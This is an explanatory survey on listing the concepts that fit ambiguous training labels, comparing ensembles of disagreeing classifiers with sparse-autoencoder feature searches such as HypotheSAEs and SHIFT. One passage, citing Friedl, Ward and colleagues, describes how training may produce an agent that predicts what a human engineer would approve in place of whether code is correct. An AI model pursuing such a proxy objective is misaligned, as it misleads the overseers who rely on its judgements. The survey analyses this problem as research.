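# Two ways to list the concepts that fit ambiguous training data: sparse autoencoder features and ensembles of disagreeing classifiers

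## What it means to list the concepts that fit ambiguous data

In supervised machine learning, a person supplies labelled examples, and an algorithm searches for a function that reproduces the labels. Usually more than one function does. Suppose the examples are photographs of cows on grass, labelled 1, and camels on sand, labelled 0. A classifier that recognises cows reproduces every label, and so does one that recognises grass. The labels don't show which classifier the person wanted, but the two would label a photograph of a cow on a beach differently.

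One response is to list the concepts that fit the labels and ask a person to choose among them. One way to build the list is with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into a large vocabulary of features. One can search this vocabulary for features that match the labels. Another way is to train an ensemble of classifiers that all fit the labels but are pushed to disagree on new inputs.

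The cow and camel example comes from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which uses it to explain an ensemble method called DivDis. The paper also describes a set of chest X-rays in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin chest drain to treat it. A standard classifier can learn to detect the drain, and then it does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

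### Four functions that fit the labels

A stands for "cow" and B for "grass". Each photograph has or lacks each property, so there are four possible kinds, and the labelled collection contains two of them.

| Photograph | Label | A | B | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Camel on sand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow on sand | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Camel on grass | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

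A function of A and B that fits the labels must give 1 in the first row and 0 in the second, but it can give either value in the other two rows. Four functions therefore fit, and the table shows them all. The number grows quickly as properties are added. If every cow also stood under a blue sky and every camel under a grey one, there would be eight kinds of photograph and labels for only two, so 2^6 = 64 functions would fit.

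Lee and colleagues remark that the label of a single cow in the desert resolves the ambiguity, which is true if the only candidates are the animal and the background. If all four functions are candidates, a label of 1 for the cow on sand still leaves "cow" and "cow or grass", and the label of a camel on grass is needed to distinguish them.

The labelled photographs are the source data. The target data are unlabelled examples from the setting where the classifier will be used, and here they include cows on sand and camels on grass. A candidate is a concept that fits the source labels, or a classifier that represents such a concept. A disagreement example is a target input on which at least two candidates differ. Data are underspecified when several hypotheses describe them equally well. Lee and colleagues take this notion from a 2020 study of deployed machine learning by D'Amour, Heller and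 others.

The cows and camels are an extreme case of this ambiguity. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "complete correlation" for cases where the candidate concepts have a correlation coefficient of exactly 1 with each other on the source data and less than 1 on the target data. If one cow in twenty stood on sand, the source labels would contain some evidence against "grass", and a training method could give those photographs extra weight. Under complete correlation there are no such photographs, so the information that separates the candidates has to come from elsewhere. The target data can supply it only if the candidates disagree on some of that data. The paper calls the share of target data on which they disagree the mix rate. If the mix rate is zero, comparing predictions on the target data cannot distinguish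 a cow detector from a grass detector.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the ACE paper, had earlier described a broader version of the problem. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, he uses "model splintering" to mean that the features someone used to define a goal break down in a new situation. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to that situation. Sometimes there is one obvious way to do this. For example, a car in a new colour is still a car. Other concepts can be extended in several ways. The everyday notion of temperature became the derivative of energy with respect to entropy in physics, and a different concept in the study of how heat and cold feel.

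Armstrong's toy case for machine learning uses pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" printed on them and of unsmiling people with the word "sad". While the face and the word always agree, nothing in the data requires a system to distinguish them. Once the system can change the text, "happy" may refer to either the expression or the printed word, and Armstrong wants the system to generate both readings as candidates. *Reward splintering for AI design* similarly treats happiness as a label for a bundle of correlated features, such as smiling and saying that one is happy. These features don't always occur together, since people with frozen face muscles can say they are happy without smiling.

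Daniels and colleagues define concept extrapolation as producing a classifier that reproduces the intended concept on the target distribution, given only labelled source data and unlabelled target data. When the concepts are completely correlated, this task has no determinate answer. They therefore set an intermediate goal, "diverse generalization", which means producing a set of classifiers, one for each correlated concept, so that a few target labels can later identify the right one.

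*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition of ambiguity that covers agents as well as classifiers. A training environment is ambiguous between the training objective U and another objective Ũ if, on every training distribution, U and Ũ have the same set of optimal policies. The paper's example is a system that learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if the engineer never errs in training, two policies are optimal: predict whether the code is correct, or predict what the engineer would say. The two policies give different answers on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Here, the code's correctness corresponds to the cow, and the engineer's approval to the grass.

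A lemma follows from the definition. If a training procedure may output any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, and the environment is ambiguous between U and some substantially different Ũ, then the procedure may output an agent that pursues Ũ outside those distributions. The lemma rules out a guarantee that the agent will keep pursuing U, but it doesn't give the probability that the agent will pursue Ũ instead. It also assumes that the procedure has no bias toward any of the solutions that fit, whereas real training procedures have strong biases.

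### How many candidates there are

A list needs some set to draw from. Lee and colleagues define it in two steps. Let F be the set of functions that a learning algorithm can express, and let L(f) be the expected loss of a function f on the source distribution. The ε-optimal set is

F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε },

that is, every function whose loss is at most ε, for some small ε. More source data of the same kind, including a held-out validation set, cannot help to choose within F^ε, because its members give nearly identical predictions there by definition. Under complete correlation the grass classifier belongs to the set even at ε = 0. The construction extends what statisticians call a Rashomon set, the collection of models that explain the same data about equally well.

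F^ε is usually infinite, since two networks with slightly different weights count as two functions. The second step groups these functions by their answers on an unlabelled set D = {x₁, …, xₙ}. Two functions f and g are equivalent if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D, so each equivalence class corresponds to one pattern of answers on D. If D contains only cows on grass and camels on sand, the four functions in the table fall into a single class. Adding a cow on sand to D splits them into two classes of two, and also adding a camel on grass separates all four.

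The set is now finite but still very large. With two possible answers for each of n target points, there are up to 2^n patterns, which is about a million for twenty photographs and more than 10^30 for a hundred. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) recall in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that modern networks can fit even random labels. A network can therefore reproduce every source label and also nearly any answers that someone assigns to the target photographs. If the target data consist of fifty cows on sand and fifty camels on grass, the four functions of A and B account for four of the 2^100 patterns. Some of the others follow a concept that nobody thought of, such as the direction in which the animal faces. Most assign 1 to one cow on sand and 0 to the next on no principle that a person could state.

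A usable list therefore has to be restricted to natural concepts, those a person would recognise as a possible meaning of the label. Disagreement between classifiers does not impose this restriction by itself. Benoit and colleagues tested DivDis and a related method, D-BAT, and found that the results depended heavily on the network's architecture and pretraining. Switching from the best choice to the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Evidently, the architecture and pretraining partly determined whether the methods picked out natural concepts. Daniels and colleagues instead assume explicitly that the boundaries of human concepts run through sparsely populated regions of a network's representation space. They appeal to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that many different learners arrive at the same concepts.

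The target data also narrow the list. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of training images that show either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use hundreds, such as the upper left curve of the top zero. If the unlabelled target images include a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits vary independently, but the curves within each digit still occur together. If the images include digits with one half exchanged, finer features vary independently too. Which distinctions belong on the list therefore depends on the situations in which the classifier will be used. Armstrong adds that the number two reflects a human judgement about which features are important, so a person must still supply part of the restriction.

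### Why ordinary training returns one candidate

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the source data and outputs a single function from the ε-optimal set. Which function it outputs depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit equally well. The best-documented such bias in neural networks is simplicity bias. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines it as favouring simpler hypotheses even when more complex and possibly more robust ones fit the data equally well.

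In the MNIST-CIFAR dataset that Shah and colleagues built in 2020, each input joins a handwritten digit to a colour photograph. One class pairs a zero with a car and the other pairs a one with a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit and did not change when the photograph was swapped for another. Larger networks, regularisation and adversarial training did not help, and neither did an ensemble of independently trained networks, because each member also relied on the digit. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), Shah and colleagues also found that simplicity bias can harm generalisation even when the simpler feature predicts the label less well.

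A concept that does not influence a network's predictions may still be present inside the network. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* applies a spectral analysis to the same task, treating the top ranks as the most important features, and reports that under this analysis networks do attend to the photographs. If that result holds more widely, it favours methods that search a network's internals for candidate concepts over methods that look only at its predictions.

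*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains the preference for simpler concepts in terms of description length. It proposes that a learner behaves like a compressor, minimizing the combined length of a description of the hypothesis and a description of the labels that the hypothesis fails to predict. A simple shortcut has a short description, but its errors add up as the data grow, and eventually a more complex feature gives a shorter total. Experiments on a partly synthetic benchmark followed the predicted sequence. When two concepts are completely correlated in the source data, no errors accumulate to drive this switch. "Grass" makes no errors there, so a million more cows on grass add nothing to its total description length, and the learner continues to prefer the simpler of the two concepts.

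The single output also doesn't have to be a recognisable concept. When no feature is much simpler than the rest, training can produce a classifier that uses a blend of features. Lee and colleagues trained independent models on a toy problem with three input dimensions and found that each model used a roughly equal mix of all three. For the photographs, such a classifier would add up evidence of cow and evidence of grass, so its answer for a cow on sand would depend on how much sand is in the frame.

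### Heads and latents

An ensemble such as DivDis, D-BAT or ACE represents each candidate as a head, which is one of several classifiers trained together or in turn. A head may be a small output layer on a shared network, as in DivDis, or a complete separate network, as in D-BAT. One part of the training objective rewards every head for fitting the source labels, and another rewards the heads for differing on the target data. The procedure outputs each head's predictions but doesn't name the heads. For example, head 1 might label a cow on sand as 1 while head 2 labels it as 0.

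A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from a model that already exists. When the model processes an input, one of its layers produces a vector x of D numbers, its activations. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the standard construction. An encoder turns x into a second vector z with M entries, where M can be larger than D, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original. Training minimises

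‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second sums the absolute values of z's entries, which drives most of them to zero, and a larger λ makes z sparser. A common variant drops the second term and keeps only the K largest entries, with K much smaller than M. Both versions are based on the idea that a dataset may involve many concepts while a single sentence or image involves few. Each entry of z is a latent, and the M latents make up the dictionary. In an early experiment on a small language model, individual latents responded to Arabic text or to citations in scientific papers.

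This objective does not use the labels. A dictionary for the photographs might contain latents for cows, grass, fences and clouds, whether or not they relate to the labels, and someone must then find the latents that match the source labels. The dictionary is also likely to list "cow" and "grass" but not "cow or grass", because sparsity tends to produce atomic concepts, which the user must then combine. An ensemble can return a combination as readily as a single concept, because a head only has to fit the labels and differ from the other heads.

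A latent also starts without a name, but Peng and colleagues describe a way to give it one. A language model compares texts that activate the latent strongly with texts that do not, and proposes a candidate description of what the first group has in common. A second pass checks the description by marking which further texts contain the concept and comparing the marks with the latent's actual values. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful for finding concepts that nobody specified beforehand. They concede that simpler methods have done better in large evaluations at detecting a concept the user can already name.

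### Coverage and adjudication

A list of candidates can fail by leaving out the concept that the person had in mind. Coverage is the number of relevant candidates that a list contains. It matters because, as Benoit and colleagues point out, a selection stage can choose only from what the first stage found. In small problems, one can check coverage directly. Lee and colleagues trained twenty linear heads on points in a plane, with labels only in two opposite quadrants, and the resulting boundaries spanned the whole range of straight lines consistent with the labels. For photographs, nobody knows the whole range of concepts that fit, so experimenters usually build two known concepts into a dataset and count how many of them a method recovers. This test is limited because a list may contain both concepts and still lack a third that fits the labels just as well.

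A complete list can also be of no use to the person who has to choose from it. How the person makes this choice, called adjudication, depends on the form the candidates take. If the candidates are sets of predictions, the person labels a few examples on which they disagree and keeps the candidate that matches the labels. A person can label a cow on sand in a second. But in the code example of Friedl and colleagues, the two candidates disagree on exactly the programs that the engineer misjudges, so the engineer would choose the wrong candidate every time. Given a description such as "code that a reviewer would approve", the engineer could reject that candidate without judging any programs, but would have to trust that the description is accurate. A latent described as "grass" may respond to any green texture, and a person who accepts or rejects it by name would then be judging a concept that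 the model does not use.

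## Finding dictionary features that predict the labels

A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of latents, but few of them are related to a given set of labels. Researchers usually find those few by measuring how well each latent's activations predict the labels on the source data, keeping the best predictors, and having a language model describe them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HypotheSAEs, a method based on this idea. The method is designed for researchers who have a large collection of texts, each with an outcome attached, such as headlines and the clicks each received, and want a list of concepts that predict the outcome. The outcome corresponds to the label in the cow and camel example.

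### From a pretrained model to a list of descriptions

The user first chooses a pretrained model, one of its layers, and an SAE for that layer. HypotheSAEs uses an OpenAI model that turns each text into an embedding of 1,536 numbers, and trains a new SAE on the embeddings of the user's own texts. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead use a ready-made SAE with 65,536 latents for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also favours ready-made SAEs, and treats their original training on an outside corpus as the step that generates the hypotheses.

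Training the SAE on an outside corpus has a clear advantage when the data is ambiguous. Suppose someone trains an SAE only on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A single "cow on grass" latent is enough to reconstruct the cow photographs, and the sparsity constraint favours one active latent over two. The dictionary may then contain no separate latents for "cow" and "grass", in which case no later step can recover them. The SAE's training data should therefore include cows without grass and grass without cows, either from a general corpus or from the unlabelled target data.

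Next, the user runs every source example through the model and the SAE, which gives a table with one row per example and one column per latent. A language model produces separate activations for each token (a word or part of a word), so the user has to reduce these to one number per latent for each text. Jiang and colleagues take the highest activation in the text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, take the activation on the last token. HypotheSAEs doesn't need this step because its embedding model gives one vector for the whole text.

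The user then scores the latents against the labels. One simple rule is the separation score,

S(z) = | E[y | z fires] − E[y | z does not fire] |,

where y is the label and a latent z fires if its activation exceeds a threshold. A latent that fires on every cow photograph and no camel photograph has a score of 1. HypotheSAEs selects latents differently, with a lasso, which is a regression that predicts the labels from all the latents together and charges a penalty for every coefficient. With Z as the table of activations and N as the number of examples, it minimises

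(1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁.

The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The program adjusts λ until the number of nonzero coefficients equals the number of hypotheses the user asked for.

HypotheSAEs then has a language model describe each selected latent by contrasting ten texts that activate it strongly with ten that activate it weakly. Weakly activating texts are harder to distinguish from the strong ones than random texts would be, which makes the description more precise. The language model writes several descriptions, and a cheaper model marks which of 200 texts fit each one. HypotheSAEs keeps the description whose marks best match the latent's activations.

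The last step is to check the descriptions on held-out text. A language model marks which held-out texts contain the described concept, and the user tests whether those marks predict the labels. Movva and colleagues prove an inequality that connects this test with the earlier scoring. If ẑ is the described concept and z is the latent, then

S(ẑ) ≥ S(z) − δ, where δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[ẑ = 0], Pr[z = 0]).

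Suppose a latent fires on exactly the examples with label 1, which make up half of the data, so S(z) = 1. If its description has precision and recall of 0.9, then δ = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the description's separation score is at least 0.8.

This guarantee is weaker when the data are ambiguous. If a latent responds to grass and the language model describes it as "shows a cow", the description has perfect precision and recall on the source data, because every photograph with grass also has a cow. Testing on more held-out photographs of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. The examples used to describe and check a latent therefore need to come from a wider collection, in which grass and cows occur separately.

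### Tests of HypotheSAEs

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* includes three tasks with known answers. They use 11,979 Wikipedia articles and about 21,000 bills from the US Congress, which people had already sorted into fine-grained topics. A text is labeled 1 if it belongs to any of the five most common topics, and each method has to recover those topics from the labels. A harder version of the Wikipedia task uses fifteen topics.

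Three further tasks had no known answer. The first used pairs of headlines for the same article, labeled by which one drew more clicks. The second used 200,000 Yelp restaurant reviews with their star ratings, and the third used speeches from the 2005–07 Congress with the speaker's party. Each method generated twenty hypotheses per dataset. GPT-4o-mini annotated each held-out text for all twenty hypotheses, and the experimenters counted how many had a significant coefficient in a joint regression.

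HypotheSAEs was compared with three other methods. BERTopic clusters text embeddings and names the clusters. NLParam trains a small network to predict the label and uses a language model to name the network's neurons. HypoGeniC prompts a language model to generate hypotheses from labelled examples, then to generate new ones based on the examples that the old ones got wrong. In the table, F1 measures how well the recovered concepts match the true topics, where 1 is a perfect match.

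| Method | F1, 5 Wikipedia topics | F1, 15 Wikipedia topics | F1, 5 bill topics | Significant hypotheses, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 45 |
| BERTopic | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 23 |
| NLParam | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 24 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 20 |

The SAE itself accounts for much of the advantage. When the experimenters replaced it with other representations and kept the rest of the procedure, the best variant produced 30 significant hypotheses instead of 45. Its descriptions also matched its features less closely, with an average F1 of 0.64 against 0.84. HypotheSAEs is also cheaper and faster than NLParam and HypoGeniC, which use a language model to mark every training example. On the full set of Yelp reviews, that would cost over $500 and take 78 hours, compared with about $1 and 20 minutes for HypotheSAEs. The experimenters therefore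 limited these two methods to 20,000 training examples. This was far more than either had used in its original publication, but it may have weakened their results on the larger datasets.

Three computational science researchers also rated the significant hypotheses for headlines and speeches. By majority vote, they found 24 of the 30 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs helpful and 29 interpretable. Twenty-three were both, compared with seven for BERTopic, the next best method. The hypotheses are specific enough to dispute. For example, headlines that mention being surprised or shocked got more clicks, and headlines that directly ask the reader a question got fewer.

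These are good results for a person who wants readable candidates, but they are weak evidence about coverage under complete correlation. In the Wikipedia task, each of the five topics explains a different part of the positive labels, so the correct list contains all five partial explanations. For the cow photographs, "cow" and "grass" each explain all the labels, and the person wants only one of them. The count of significant hypotheses would even penalise a list for including both, because a joint regression measures only what each concept adds to the others, and two concepts that always agree add nothing to each other.

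### How lasso can hide an alternative

The lasso that selects the latents has the same problem. Take four source photographs, two of cows on grass and two of camels on sand. The cow latent has an activation of 1 on each cow photograph, the grass latent has an activation of 2 on the same photographs, and both are at 0 on the camels. The regression's prediction for a cow photograph is p = β_cow + 2β_grass, and the quantity that lasso minimises is

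½(1 − p)² + λ(|β_cow| + |β_grass|).

To produce a given p, the cow latent needs a coefficient of p, but the grass latent needs only p/2. The penalty grows with the coefficients, so it is smaller for the grass latent. With λ = 0.2, the minimum total is 0.095, at β_grass = 0.45 and β_cow = 0. The best solution that uses only the cow latent has a coefficient of 0.8 and a total of 0.18. Lasso therefore selects "grass" and drops "cow", only because the grass latent has larger activations.

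If both latents have an activation of 1, they tie, because every split of a total coefficient of 0.8 between them gives the same minimum of 0.18. A program that starts from zero and updates one coefficient at a time gives the whole 0.8 to whichever latent it updates first and leaves the other at zero. Rescaling all the latents to the same spread doesn't solve the problem, since it only turns the first case into a tie. Logistic lasso, which is more common for yes-or-no labels, behaves the same way because its loss also depends on the two latents only through their weighted sum.

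Real latents are noisy, so exact ties are rare, but noise can make the omission worse. Suppose there are 100 photographs of cows on grass and 100 of camels on sand, and each latent's activation is either 0 or 1. The grass latent fires on 98 of the cow photographs but not on two taken at dusk. The cow latent fails on the same two and on three more in which the cow is partly hidden. A third latent, for dusk, fires only on those two dusk photographs. None of the three latents fires on a camel photograph.

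| Latent | Cow photographs on which it fires | Separation score | Selected by a lasso with two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 98 | 0.98 | yes |
| Cow | 95 | 0.95 | no |
| Dusk | 2 | 0.51 | yes |

Every photograph that activates the cow latent also activates the grass latent, so the cow latent can't improve a regression that already includes grass. The dusk latent can, because it is active on the two photographs where the grass latent is not. The cow latent's coefficient is zero at every positive λ, so even a longer list would leave it out. A user would see "grass" and "dusk" and might conclude that the labels had nothing to do with cows.

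Scoring each latent separately puts grass and cow at the top, because neither latent's score depends on the other latents. The choice of score still affects the order. Kantamneni and colleagues rank latents by the difference between their mean activation on examples labeled 1 and on examples labeled 0. In the four-photograph example, this difference is 2 for grass and 1 for cow, so a latent with small activations could be left out of a short list. The separation score counts only whether a latent fires, so the size of the activations doesn't affect it.

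Separate scoring isn't better for every purpose. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) compared the two rules on congressional bills, with known differences planted between two groups of texts. A language model rated how similar the recovered differences were to the planted ones, from 0 to 1. Lasso scored higher in three of the four conditions, for example 0.56 against 0.49, though the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. With only three or five places on the list, a second latent for the same concept wastes a place. None of the conditions was built to contain two completely correlated concepts, so the experiment doesn't show how the rules compare in that case.

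### Telling duplicates from alternatives

Scoring each latent separately produces a long and repetitive list. A large dictionary may have latents for cows, cow heads, horns, cattle herds, grass, meadows and fences, and all of them may score close to 1. Someone has to merge the duplicates while keeping "cow" and "grass" separate, but on the source data these two fire together as reliably as "grass" and "meadow" do.

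Jiang and colleagues describe a search that helps with this. For every pair of latents, they measure how much more often the two fire together than chance would predict, and how similar their descriptions are in meaning. They discard pairs such as "dog" and "pet", which occur together and have similar descriptions, and keep pairs that often occur together but have very different descriptions. In the cow photographs, "cow" and "grass" would be such a pair.

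To test the search, the experimenters added ten artificial texts to 990 ordinary ones. Some were in Croatian and full of emojis, and others explained baseball rules in slang. The search recovered these planted combinations. A language model asked to find correlations in the same texts succeeded only some of the time, and its answers changed when the experimenters shuffled the texts. On a collection of real internet comments, the search found that latents for offensive language fired together with latents for race, gender and religion. A classifier trained to detect offensive comments in that collection could learn to detect mentions of religion instead, so a list of concepts that fit the labels should include religion.

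The search relies on the descriptions, so a wrong description could cause it to discard a real alternative. The target data provide a second check that doesn't depend on descriptions. Latents for "grass" and "meadow" should still fire together on the target photographs, while the "cow" latent should fire without the "grass" latent on photographs of cows on sand. This check works only if the mix rate is above zero. Photographs where only one of the two latents fires are also natural disagreement examples to show a person.

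Jiang and colleagues also score each latent separately when they compare datasets, which amounts to predicting which dataset a text came from. For each latent, they subtract the share of texts on which it fires in one dataset from the share in the other. On film descriptions with known genres, the five latents with the largest differences had an average similarity of 0.75 to the true difference. Jiang and colleagues also found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities in a question more often than nine other models. Having a language model read the texts and propose differences, without an SAE, cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences.

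### Controlling for a concept the person can already name

Sometimes the person knows one of the alternatives in advance and wants to see what else predicts the labels. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, face this situation with preference data, the records of which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. Developers use these records to train language models, and it is well known that people often prefer the longer answer. The method trains an SAE with 32 latents on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers. For each latent z_j, it then fits a separate regression,

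Pr(first answer preferred) = σ(α + β_j z_j + γℓ),

where ℓ is the difference in length and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Since each latent has its own regression, it competes with length but not with the other 31 latents. Before this step, the method discards every latent whose description fails a check on 300 held-out pairs.

Across five datasets, 47 latents significantly predicted people's choices. Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 41 of them helpful and all 47 interpretable. For one dataset, some people had also written down their reasons, which the method never saw. In 60% of cases, the reason matched at least one of the four latents active on the pair they chose between, compared with 33% for four random inactive latents.

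The descriptions also let a person spot patterns that the labels weren't meant to capture, reject them, and correct the data. In data from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, an answer that refused the user's request was 31 percentage points less likely to win, and the winning answer was often toxic. The votes therefore partly measured willingness to comply with harmful requests. Relabelling the affected examples improved a model's score on a safety benchmark by 37% without reducing its general performance.

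*What's in My Human Feedback?* also points out that a dataset can't reveal a preference between secular and traditional values if the two answers in every pair express the same values. A separate problem arises when the answers differ in values but the secular one is always longer by the same amount. The values latent and the length difference then carry the same information, so a regression that includes both can't distinguish a preference for secular answers from a preference for longer ones.

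Xu and colleagues extend this kind of control to any categories a researcher names, which they call covariates. In one of their examples, a study of political speech, talk of national parks predicted the speaker's party because public land is unevenly spread across the states, not because the parties disagree about parks. Their main method groups the texts by covariate and subtracts each group's averages from its labels and activations. It then runs lasso on what remains, giving more weight to texts from small groups.

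For example, suppose the photographs show 95 cows on grass, five cows on sand, and 100 camels on sand, and the researcher names the background as the covariate. In the grass group, every label is 1, so nothing remains after the subtraction. In the sand group, the cow latent still matches the labels, while the grass latent is always 0. Lasso can therefore only select the cow latent.

In the experiments on bills, the method kept its advantage even when the relevant topics were rare. In the most unbalanced condition, it reached a similarity of 0.73 to the planted differences, compared with 0.39 for ordinary lasso. It failed when the direction of a difference reversed between groups, for example when a topic marked one set of texts before 2011 and the other afterwards. To handle this, Xu and colleagues propose adding the product of each latent and each covariate to the regression, which raised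 the similarity from 0.48 to 0.60. Specialists also rated hypotheses from real speeches and classroom transcripts. They preferred hypotheses that only the main method found to those that only ordinary lasso found, by 3.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale, but this comparison used only five hypotheses from each method.

Neither version helps when the correlation is complete. If no cow stands on sand, all the labels within each group are the same, so the subtraction leaves only zeros. Multiplying the cow latent by an indicator for grass reproduces the cow latent. The methods also require the researcher to name the covariate, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the methods cannot discover which covariates matter. A researcher who can already name "grass" doesn't need the dictionary to find that alternative.

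### The probing and steering benchmarks

The strongest evidence against using SAEs comes from tests where the concept is given. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. For each task, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's activations. Some probes used the 16 or 128 SAE latents whose mean activation differed most between the two labels. The others used the raw activations, with logistic regression and four other standard methods.

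To judge whether SAEs were useful, the experimenters imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average result on the test data. They also found no meaningful improvement when training examples were few, classes were unbalanced or labels were incorrect.

They also tested the probes on inputs that had changed since training, which is closer to the problem of ambiguous labels. On eight tasks, they altered the test texts, for example by translating them, and logistic regression on raw activations often did better than the SAE probe. They then tried to improve the SAE probe on three tasks using the descriptions of its latents. In one task, the probe had to detect the phrase "living room". Its eight best latents included one described as mentions of living rooms and one described as objects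 related to scientific experiments. They had a language model rank the eight by relevance and removed the lowest-ranked ones. Keeping only the top latent improved the AUC, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another. For the third task, they concluded that the probe needed all eight latents. Choosing latents by description can improve a classifier on new inputs, but the gains were small, and a concept doesn't always correspond to a single latent.

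Peng and colleagues summarise a second benchmark, by Wu and others (2025), which used 500 concepts and artificial texts that did or did not contain them. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE did. The benchmark also tested steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include a chosen concept. Prompting and further training both worked better than increasing the value of an SAE latent.

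In reply, Peng and colleagues distinguish tasks where the concept is an input from tasks where it is an output. In both benchmarks, the experimenter supplies the concept, and the method has to detect or produce it. Raw activations have an advantage in detection because an SAE's reconstruction loses some of their information. In hypothesis generation, nobody supplies the concept. A logistic regression on raw activations returns a direction that a person can't read, because it lies in a space of thousands of dimensions, while a dictionary provides a list that a person can search.

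Listing the concepts that fit ambiguous labels is mostly a discovery task, because the person who labelled the cows knows the concept "cow" but may never have thought of "grass". The benchmarks are also unsuited to this task because they measure accuracy. A probe can perfectly separate cows on grass from camels on sand while revealing only one of the concepts that fit, or a blend of several.

The distinction does not explain all the negative evidence, however. Kantamneni and colleagues report that SAEs at first seemed promising for identifying spurious correlations and faulty datasets, but that simple methods without SAEs achieved similar results. Finding an unexpected correlation in a dataset is discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense. HypotheSAEs, by contrast, did better than its variants without an SAE, so the advantage of a dictionary probably depends on the task and on how much effort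 researchers put into the alternatives.

Peng and colleagues also argue that unreliable latents do less harm in discovery, because a person can test a proposed concept directly by marking which examples have it. This test would rule out a description like "objects related to scientific experiments" if the concept did not predict the labels. It would not help the person choose between "cow" and "grass", since both predict the labels in the source data. Once the person has chosen "cow", the concept is known, so the benchmarks apply again. To classify new photographs, the person would probably do better to label some cows on sand and camels on grass and train an ordinary probe than to rely on the cow latent.

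## Finding dictionary features that a trained model relies on

Choosing latents by how well they predict the labels shows which concepts fit the data, but not which ones a particular classifier uses. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell the photographs of cows and camels apart by detecting grass. Switching off the cow latent inside the network doesn't change its answers, but switching off the grass latent makes it fail on the cow photographs.

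Attribution measures how much each latent contributes to a model's output. Someone who wants to repair a classifier needs this information, because removing a concept that the classifier ignores has no effect. But an attribution list can omit possible meanings of the labels. If the classifier ignores "cow", the list will leave it out, even though "cow" fits the labels as well as "grass" does and may be the concept the person wanted.

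### The indirect effect of a latent

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for repairing classifiers. SHIFT ranks latents by their effect on a classifier. A person then reads the highest-ranking ones, and the method removes those the person considers irrelevant to the task. It needs no labelled examples that separate the candidate concepts, so it can work even when those concepts are completely correlated in the training data.

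The ranking uses a quantity called the indirect effect. Let m(x) be the classifier's loss on an example x, which is −log of the probability it gives to the correct label. The indirect effect of a latent a is

IE(a; x) = m(x | a set to 0) − m(x).

To compute it, one runs the model normally, runs it again with the latent set to zero, and subtracts the first loss from the second. A large positive value means the classifier relied on the latent. A more general version sets the latent to its value on a second input instead of to zero. For example, comparing "The teacher" with "The teachers" shows which latents a language model uses to choose between "is" and "are".

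Suppose the photograph classifier computes a score s = 0.5 × cow + 3 × grass and turns it into a probability with the logistic function. Both latents have an activation of 1 on a photograph of a cow on grass.

| Latent | Separation score | Normal loss | Loss with the latent at 0 | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1 | 0.030 | 0.474 | 0.444 |
| Cow | 1 | 0.030 | 0.049 | 0.019 |

The separation score, which compares latents with the labels, can't distinguish the two. The indirect effect is more than twenty times larger for grass.

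Running the model again for every latent would take too long, so Marks and colleagues use approximations. The simplest, attribution patching, multiplies the slope of the loss with respect to the latent by the change in the latent:

IE(a; x) ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (0 − a).

A few passes through the network give this estimate for all latents at once. The estimate can be far too low when the classifier is already confident, because the loss is then almost flat. In the example, the estimate for grass is 0.088 instead of 0.444. A slower method, integrated gradients, averages the slope at ten points between zero and the latent's actual value, and gives 0.50. Marks and colleagues compared both approximations with exact effects and found that attribution patching was usually accurate but underestimated effects in the model's early layers, so they used integrated gradients.

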